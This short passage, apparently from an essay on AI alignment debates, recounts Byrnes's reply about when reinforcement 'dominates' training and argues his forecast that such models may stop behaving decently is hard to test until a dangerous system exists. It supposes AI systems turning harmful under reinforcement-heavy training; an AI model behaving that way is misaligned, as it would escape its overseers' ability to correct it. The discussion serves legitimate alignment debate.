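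A commenter asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if models stayed decent even when reinforcement dominated their training. Byrnes replied that people usually take "dominated" to mean that reinforcement uses more computing power than pretraining, whereas he means that pretraining no longer has any real influence. This is consistent with his argument, but it makes his forecast hard to test in time. As long as models behave decently, he can say that imitation still has enough influence. By his own account, the evidence against the optimists would arrive only with a system that is already dangerous.
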